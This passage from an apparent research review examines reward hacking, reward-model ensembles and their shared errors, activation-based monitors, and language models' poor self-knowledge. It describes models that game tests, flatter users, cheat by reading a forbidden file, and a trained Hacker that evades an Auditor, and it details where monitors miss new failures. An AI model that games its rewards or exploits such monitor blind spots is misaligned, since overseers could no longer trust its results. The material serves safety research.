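How much a limit reduces performance depends on the task. In the toy system without the flaw, picking from the top 1% gives an expected quality of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000 answers and 3.4 for the best of a million. That is a moderate loss in exchange for protection against unknown errors. But if only one answer in a million solves a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds a solution at most once in 10,000 tries, because it can make any outcome at most 100 times as likely. Loosening that limit enough to make rare successes common would also allow equally rare failures to become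 common.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results vary just as much. In traffic control and insulin dosing, their chi-squared limit kept about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in pandemic response it kept only 11%. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss of performance. They expect their approach to allow results somewhat above human level but below the best achievable.

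Developers can apply strict limits selectively. If a program can check a mathematical proof, an optimizer can search without limit for a proof of a given statement, because passing the check is the goal. Developers can also restrict only the kind of optimization they fear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a set time horizon, which removes the incentive for elaborate long-term schemes without hindering performance over shorter periods. Where neither option is available, a better reference policy reduces the performance lost to strict limits, because a policy that often produces good answers needs little further selection.

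## Can an evaluator's own signals reveal the errors that optimization exploits?

Limiting optimization sacrifices performance even where the reward model is right. The developer would lose less performance if she could tell which scores are wrong. Pessimism relies on the reward model's uncertainty to identify them, which assumes that uncertainty is high wherever a score is badly wrong. The opposing view is that some errors don't show up in the model's own signals and can be found only with outside labels.

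### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Much of this debate goes back to an experiment in *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on general text, which developers then fine-tune on preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and sample of the training text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in dialogue, and summarizing documents without factual errors.

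The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared only when the models selected answers. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half of the time, on both Reddit summaries and dialogue and at every size.

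Because of the winner's curse, a model should rate the answers it selects more highly than other models do. But models from the same pretraining run also overrated those answers, while models from other runs scored them much lower. Some of the errors therefore came from pretraining, and fine-tuning with new seeds did not remove them. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's answers also diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

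Pessimism depends on growing disagreement among the models in an ensemble. In best-of-n on Reddit posts, the average of five models from different pretraining runs picked summaries that beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for five models from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for one model. However, rules that penalized disagreement generally did no better than the plain average. Most of the benefit came from cancelling errors rather than from treating disagreement as a warning.

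The amount of overoptimization the researchers found also depended on the judge. When they judged the results of reinforcement learning with the larger reward model, ensembles from different pretraining runs overoptimized only at the smallest size. That reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The researchers found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that had not been trained on those data.

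### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the optimized answers differed from anything in the preference data, and found five.

- In dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage that these summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
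- Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The same summaries contained fewer numbers.

The last two changes are easy to understand, since a summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained against single members of an ensemble drifted in the same directions as the policy trained against all five. They agreed less closely on lists, where the ensemble's policy reached 50% but only three of the five single-member policies did.

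Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the line between good and bad, where small differences in training change the verdict. Far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization moves answers away from the line and into that region, so low disagreement can hide the errors the developer needs to detect.

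These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles showed no overoptimization in best-of-n. In that experiment, the same gold model supplied the labels and defined the true reward, so apart from randomly flipped labels, there was no labelling bias for the ensemble members to share. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments, which probably explains part of the difference.

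In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had earlier found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. They used ensembles to choose which comparisons people should label next, and choosing the most uncertain comparisons did no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues confirmed that using members with different pretraining helps but isn't enough.

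### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

One could hope that a more varied ensemble would solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores can reveal a shared error without further assumptions. With two judges on a common scale, an answer's scores are

$$r_1 = q + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + e_2,$$

where q is its true quality and e₁ and e₂ are the judges' errors. Now take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer, add it to the quality and subtract it from both errors:

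$$r_1 = (q + h) + (e_1 - h), \qquad r_2 = (q + h) + (e_2 - h).$$

The scores have not changed, so they fit both accounts equally well. In the toy system with one flawed answer in 1,000, suppose both judges give the flawed answer a 10. Its quality may be 10, with no error, or −5, with an error of 15 from each judge. The judges agree perfectly in both cases. Adding more judges doesn't help distinguish the two cases if they all make the same mistake.

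The proof requires errors to average zero over all candidates, but this condition rules out very little. It still holds if we count the flawed answer's error as quality and lower the quality of every other answer by only about 0.015.

Afrin and Shihab also show how disagreement relates to the error that an optimizer can exploit. Suppose the two judges' errors each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. The optimizer exploits the average of the two errors, which has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, has expected value σ²(1 − ρ)/2. The table sets σ² to 1.

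| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the exploitable error grows and the disagreement shrinks. The developer can't calculate the exploitable error from the disagreement, because she doesn't know σ². A disagreement of 0.05 could also come from two accurate judges with uncorrelated errors of variance 0.1, whose average error would have a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.95.

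For J judges, the variance v of the average error is

$$v = \frac{1 + (J-1)\rho}{J}\,\sigma^2.$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ². If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the top-scoring candidate out of K is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the averaged error. For 1,000 candidates and σ² = 1, this limit is 1.7 for five judges with uncorrelated errors and 2.9 if the correlation is 0.5.

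A modest correlation between judges' errors doesn't guarantee safety, because a rare shared flaw hardly affects it. If each judge's error is independent noise with variance 1 plus a 15-point error that all judges share on one answer in 1,000, the correlation is only 0.18. Averaging many judges removes the noise but leaves the flawed answer's score at 10.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, four judges reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. In another, on school mathematics problems, five judges together picked right answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. Taking the judges' lowest score or penalizing their disagreement gave no clear improvement over averaging their scores. The policy that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, which left little room for any method of combining scores to do better.

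### Checking the judges against outside anchors

A developer who wants to measure the shared error needs an anchor, an estimate of quality from outside the ensemble. A stronger judge can serve as the anchor, but its own mistakes distort the measurement. If it reports q + η, where q is the true quality and η is the anchor's error, the ensemble's average error ē appears to be ē − η, as if every judge shared the anchor's mistake. For example, if the true variance of ē is 0.6 and the anchor has independent noise of variance 0.5, the developer measures 1.1. The figure of 1.5 independent judges above has this problem because Afrin and Shihab measured it against another learned judge, so the true number may be higher.

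Their remedy is to use two anchors with errors η₁ and η₂, and to average the product of the two measurements:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)\right] = \operatorname{Var}(\bar e).$$

If the anchors' errors average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the judges' errors, every term in the expanded product except ē² averages to zero, and the developer recovers the true 0.6. In simulations that met these conditions, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the right value no matter how noisy the anchors were.

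Real anchors may not meet the conditions. If both anchors share the judges' bias toward lists, that error cancels in ē − η and the estimate misses it. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate learned judge. When they compared two learned judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the judges evidently measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts, where developers most need a reward model.

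The method also requires a lot of data. On mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the ensemble's error from 80 pairs of answers. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the limit was useless. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Looking inside the models

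The proof concerns only scores. A reward model reduces thousands of activations to one number, so two answers with equal scores can have very different activations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a move towards monitoring these internal states instead of only outputs and KL divergence.

However, activations alone don't show whether an answer is good or bad, so the same algebra applies until someone adds outside information, either labelled examples or an assumption, such as that exploits look unlike ordinary answers. Activations might make a few labels much more useful.

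The contrast with scores is clearest in an early study of reward models under distribution shift. Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, replaced, inserted or deleted random words in summaries. With moderate scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident just outside its training data. With heavy scrambling, confidence caught up. To detect the shift, they used the energy score,

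$$-\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers and a higher value indicates less familiar input. It detected heavily scrambled summaries more easily than lightly scrambled ones. But it would be a bad guard against an optimizer. Rewards of 1 and 2 give −2.3, while rewards of 1 and 10 give −10, so raising a reward by any means makes the answer look more familiar.

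Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, examined the policy's hidden states, which are its activations as it reads an answer. For each of 100 prompts, they manually sorted answers from reinforcement learning into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. In an example from the paper, the reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the policy apologized constantly. They averaged each answer's last-layer hidden states and compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The mean similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting answers, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploiting answer and a normal one.

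The two groups clearly differ, but this is not yet a detector, because the researchers already knew which group each answer belonged to and did not test whether a boundary drawn around one exploit would catch another. A filter that simply counted apologies might have separated some of the same answers.

They also fed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and kept updating a small part of it during training. The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, though this was measured on ordinary held-out preference pairs, not exploits. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit in later tests, so the hidden states do carry useful information about quality.

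A detector can work without labelled examples of exploits if it assumes that exploits will be outliers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model with an information bottleneck, which discards information that does not help predict preferences. It then measures how far each answer is from the reference policy's answers using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each internal feature normally varies. The share of answers that were extreme outliers rose as reward hacking set in. But *InfoRM* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward model, reports that outliers in a standard reward model do not necessarily correspond to overoptimized answers. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how the developer trained the reward model.

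### Detectors trained on known hacks

Detectors do considerably better when they have examples of hacking to learn from. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to exploit a frozen reward model. It also trained a classifier, the Auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's activations. The Hacker received a higher reward if it escaped detection.

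Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so they needed a rule for choosing examples. For each prompt, they took the direction in activation space from the rejected answer in the preference data to the preferred one. They then calculated

$$S = (1 - C)\,G,$$

where C is the cosine similarity between that direction and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer. G is how far the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If those two score 2 and 1 and the Hacker's answer scores 5, G is 3. With C = 0.2, S is 2.4 and the answer is a likely exploit. With C = 0.9, S is only 0.3.

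Afrin and Shihab's proof allows for extra assumptions, such as the assumption that real improvements should move the activations the same way human preferences do. An exploit that exaggerates whatever set the preferred answer apart, such as extra length, could go undetected.

The trained Auditor then reduced the reward of suspicious answers during ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

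| Method | Sycophantic answers | Programs that game their tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did much better than the ensemble and also beat Bukharin and colleagues' method, which looks for answers on which two reward models disagree. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap with Bukharin's method to biases that both reward models pick up from the same training data. The comparison with the retrained reward model is more informative, because both methods used the Hacker's answers. An Auditor trained on one type of exploit also helped suppress the others. This is some evidence of generalization, but the researchers had picked all the types (sycophancy,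 excessive length and gaming of tests) in advance. They also validated the good examples against a measure of true performance on each task, so the method used outside labels.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect reward hacking while a model is still writing. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They passed both versions' activations through sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features, and trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart. They then averaged the classifier's outputs over all tokens to get one result per answer.

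The researchers tested the classifier on new versions whose fine-tuning data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the finished answers. The F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. When the models reasoned step by step, the signal was strongest early on for Llama and towards the end for Qwen, so stopping a bad answer early would be easier with Llama.

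The mixtures were new to the classifier, but the hacks came from the same dataset. The classifier had also learned to distinguish two fine-tuned models, which is a slightly different task from distinguishing hacked answers from honest ones. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single benchmark. *IR3* (2026) reports similarly strong detection from internal features, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 and better results than a threshold on the proxy reward. However, it also used well-documented kinds of hacking.

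### Monitors that meet new kinds of failure

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested generalization much more strictly. They trained safety classifiers on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven. They also added two detectors of unfamiliar input. One used perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. The other used the Mahalanobis distance between the classifier's activations and those for safe training conversations. They set each monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

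The table shows how many failures each monitor caught with a 9-billion-parameter model. Its averages cover only the seven new kinds of failure, while the published averages, which rise from 38.8% to 45.7%, also include the familiar failures.

| Monitor | Familiar failures | Jailbreaks | Hidden tool use | Insecure code | Average of seven new kinds | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
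| Classifier | 90.8% | 46.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 31% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 90.3% | 48.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29% | 0.0% |
| Classifier and perplexity | 91.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 36% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and activations | 91.3% | 64.7% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 38% | 98.4% |
| Classifier and both | 91.1% | 70.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 39% | 97.8% |

A classifier that caught nine out of ten familiar failures missed more than two thirds of the new ones. The ensemble did not help, because its members' outputs were highly correlated. Using activations did help, which supports the view that they carry information that scores lack. However, no monitor in the table caught even a tenth of the cases of insecure code or hidden tool use. Training on more kinds of failure did not reliably help either. When Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh,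 the added variety greatly improved detection of some kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

Even a weak monitor can help people decide which answers to check. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are bad in new ways. A monitor that catches 39% of these and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest would flag 138 answers, 39 of them bad. About 28% of the flagged answers would therefore be bad, compared with 1% of a random sample.

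The Swahili results show how this plan could fail. The activation-based monitor flagged nearly all of these safe conversations, which were in a language missing from the training data. An optimizer's good new answers might look just as unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues reduced the false alarms to 7.6% by adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data, without lowering the average detection rate. But this still required outside labels, because someone first had to know that the 20 examples were harmless.

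*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used an internal signal as part of the reward. A 9-billion-parameter model learned to solve number puzzles and could cheat by opening a file it had been told not to read. Discarding the attempts that cheated did not reliably prevent cheating. When the reward also depended on an internal representation, the trained models cheated at most 0.4% of the time on chess puzzles, a task they had not trained on. This shows that honest behaviour can transfer to a new task, but both tasks tested for the same kind of cheating, peeking at something off limits.

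### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would need hacks that are both new and produced by optimization. The failures Feng and colleagues studied were new to the monitors, but they didn't come from an optimizer pursuing a reward. Huang, Xia and colleagues studied exploits that did come from an optimizer, but the researchers had already identified those exploits.

The developer would first fix a signal and its alarm threshold, using only hacks she already knows and the reference policy's answers. A suitable starting point is *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which derives directions in activation space for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, then tracks them while a model learns to hack. Each direction comes from 60 pairs of everyday sentences, none about programming. The directions correctly sorted all 20 held-out sentence pairs for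 each concept, but recognizing a sentence about a shortcut is much easier than recognizing a new exploit.

She would then optimize policies against several reward models, well past the point where quality falls. At each stage, people would score the results, or programs would where answers can be checked automatically. To pass, the signal would have to rise by the time true reward begins to fall, on hacks that were not used to design it. It would also have to stay low in runs where the policy moves just as far from its starting point but keeps improving, because otherwise it might only be measuring distance. And it should beat simple checks on the text, because a search for list formatting was enough to expose one of the hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues reported.

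The number of different kinds of hack would matter more than the number of answers, since a thousand answers that use the same hack test the signal on only one kind. If a signal caught all ten kinds in a random sample of those that optimizers find, the developer could be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% of such kinds.

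## Do language models know the limits of their own competence and conduct?

A developer could much more easily find where a model stops being reliable if the model itself contained information about where it fails. She could ask the model for a prediction or read one from its activations. The reward-hacking detectors above check one answer at a time for misbehaviour, whereas this approach would require the model to predict its own failures, often before it has produced any output.

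How well this works depends on what the model has to predict. A signal that predicts whether it will recall a birth year correctly may be useless for predicting whether it will solve a mathematics problem, finish a long programming task or behave honestly under pressure.

The answer also depends on whether the developer needs discrimination or calibration. Suppose an agent completes 22% of its tasks. If it predicts a 22% chance of success for every task, it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. If it predicts 90% for every task it will complete and 80% for the rest, it discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. A developer with some past outcomes can correct for this overconfidence by trusting only predictions above 85%, but no adjustment can separate successes from failures when every prediction is 22%.

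### Early evidence from questions and answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of self-assessment. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. To measure it, they showed a model several of its own answers to a question and asked how likely one of them was to be correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated without reference to any particular answer.

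P(True) and P(IK) both worked to some extent. Accuracy was higher on questions where a sampled answer had a P(True) above 0.5. Larger models also gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. P(IK) predictions generalized to prompts that included source material or hints towards a solution, so they probably reflected more than the topic of the question.

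### A probe that reads only the question

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions made before the model answers, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its probe is about the simplest possible and takes four steps to build.

1. Run the model on each question and save its activations at the question's last token, before it writes any of the answer.
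2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the saved activations separately over the questions it got right and those it got wrong. Call the averages $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$.
4. Take the difference, $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$, as the direction of correctness.

A new question with activations h then gets the score

$$s(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\|w\|},$$

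where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. With only two activations, for example, the averages might be (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question at (3.5, 2) scores 1.4, on the side of the right answers, while one at (2, 1) scores −0.3. These scores aren't probabilities, so the experiment measured only discrimination.

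The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions and tested it on other subjects without retraining. They compared it with an outside predictor, which was trained to predict from the text of a trivia question whether the model would get it right, with no access to the model's activations. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows the AUROC results averaged over the six models.

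| Test questions | Probe on activations | Outside predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the outside predictor did slightly better than the probe. That result alone would not show self-knowledge, because a predictor can learn which topics a model is weak on without access to its internals. But on birth years and cities, the outside predictor got much worse while the probe still worked well. The activations evidently contain information about what the model knows that a predictor can't easily get from the question's text.

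The models' stated confidence reflected little of that information and was often close to chance. On simple arithmetic, however, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, higher than the probe's 0.84.

As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to train a probe that performed robustly on factual questions, but its performance on the math benchmark GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers used. This is a failure of transfer, since probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well throughout. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, and some of them probably captured clues specific to the dataset. A developer who trains one probe on trivia and uses it as a general warning system would therefore get no useful warnings about mathematics.

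The trivia direction was also related to whether models declined to answer. Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt demanded an answer, and the questions they declined had the lowest scores, below those they attempted and got wrong.

### Why models guess when they do not know

A model can contain information showing that it doesn't know an answer and still guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often this happens on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, a group that also includes refusals and partial answers.

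The rate varies widely among leading models. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and in November Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A lower guessing rate doesn't necessarily come with more correct answers. The benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly.

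A low guessing rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly if it attempted all of them. Its guessing rate would be 100%. If it declined half of the questions at random, which takes no self-knowledge, it would give 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and its guessing rate would fall to 29%. The net score helps here because it would fall from 20 to 10.

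Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination on how developers train and grade models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 68 on average if it guesses and 60 if it declines. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 60 + 8 − 32 = 36 on average, while declining still scores 60. If a wrong answer loses k points, Chow's abstention rule is to answer only when the probability p of being correct is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

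Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because developers would still optimize for the established benchmarks that reward guessing. They want the scoring of those benchmarks to change. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave a similar reason for penalizing wrong answers when it launched its own test.

Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. How often a model guesses apparently depends heavily on training, so a high rate is weak evidence that the model lacks the information it would need to decline.

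### Predicting whether code will work

Programming problems require reasoning, and tests show whether a program works, so these problems are a good way to check whether the failure on GSM8K applies to reasoning in general.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used 444 programming problems to train and test a probe to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model's first attempt would pass. The probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. It reached an AUROC of 0.881 on problems held out from training.

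Part of the probe's performance could come from superficial clues, since the prompt's length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that varied linearly with prompt length and retrained the probe. Its AUROC fell only to 0.842. So the activations can predict success at reasoning tasks, at least when the training and test problems come from the same source.

This still doesn't establish that the model recognizes its own limits, because the problems ranged from easy to hard and the probe may have learned to recognize problems that would be hard for any similar model. Di Cicco didn't compare the probe with an outside predictor trained on the problem text, a comparison Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues made for factual questions.

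*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) examines which signals of code correctness still work when the problems come from a different source. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether their own programs were correct. Their verdicts were not very accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%. The researchers tried to predict both whether a program was correct and whether the model's verdict about it was correct.

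Predictors of the verdict did not transfer reliably between benchmarks. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen's verdicts and 0.83 for gpt-oss's on new problems from that set. On BigCodeBench, whose practical tasks make more use of software libraries, its AUROC was 0.48 for both models, slightly worse than chance. Confidence computed from the models' probabilities of "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.55 for Qwen and 0.60 for gpt-oss on BigCodeBench.

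The researchers also tried choosing more carefully which part of the activations a probe reads. They copied a small part of the activations from one judgment into another and learned which part made the second verdict match the first. When the programming language changed, the AUROC of a probe limited to this part fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 for Qwen, while the ordinary probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The limited probe had no such advantage for gpt-oss, and it also failed for Qwen when the problems changed from competition problems to practical ones.

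Predictors of program correctness transferred better, largely because they identified hard problems, which can inflate a result. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which work, and ten for a hard problem, one of which works. A predictor that gives all the easy-problem programs the same high score and all the hard-problem programs the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 programs. Among programs for the same problem, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

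Campos and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. When the programming language changed, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Such a predictor can help a developer decide which problems to send to a person, but it is much less useful for best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same question.

### Agents that expect to succeed

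Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that agents often don't get better at predicting their own success as they work through a task. They gave ten models real software problems and asked them after each action how likely they were to succeed in the end. All ten were overconfident. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose slowly even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The models trained to reason step by step did no better than the others.

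Another of their experiments shows how much calibration can matter when discrimination is mediocre. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model would therefore earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract, and nothing if it declined them all.

Every model remained overconfident even after seeing its own failures, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose considerably. Their AUROC barely changed, so the gain came mainly from greater caution. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so better probabilities would probably have led to better decisions.

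*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks, which often required changes to several files. After an agent finished a task, a second agent based on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could explore the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted success after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
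|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve discrimination and, if anything, made it worse, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution was reassuring. With only 100 tasks, however, the differences could be due to chance.

Predictions made during the work changed a lot without becoming more informative. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through. It fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to complete. A developer who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts at least as often as failed ones.

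The models tended to make the same mistake, so comparing several of them may not be safer than relying on one. For 87% of tasks, the three models agreed before the work began on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Ensembles of reward models have the same problem with shared errors.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence. For GPT, it lowered predictions for good and bad work by about the same amount (0.11 and 0.12), so it improved calibration but not discrimination. Adjusting the ordinary predictions to match known outcomes worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, asking for bugs lowered predictions more for failed work, which suggests that the reviewers found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

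More recent agents are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

Much of the larger model's advantage may come from its skill rather than better self-assessment. On the easier benchmark, the three models predicted average success rates of roughly 77% to 86%, while their actual rates ranged from 42% to 73%. If a model always expects to do well, its calibration improves as it gets better at the work. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

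### Training a model to recognize its limits

Language models may assess their own competence poorly simply because developers haven't trained them to do it well. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Prompting alone had not worked reliably.

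Each model first tried every question five times. A mathematics problem counted as within the model's ability if at least one attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for decisions that matched these results.

Training a model to assess its own ability can change that ability. When the researchers simply trained Qwen3-4B to output the correct decision, it kept only 13% of its original performance in mathematics, so many of the decisions it had learned no longer matched what it could do. They therefore retested every model's abilities after training.

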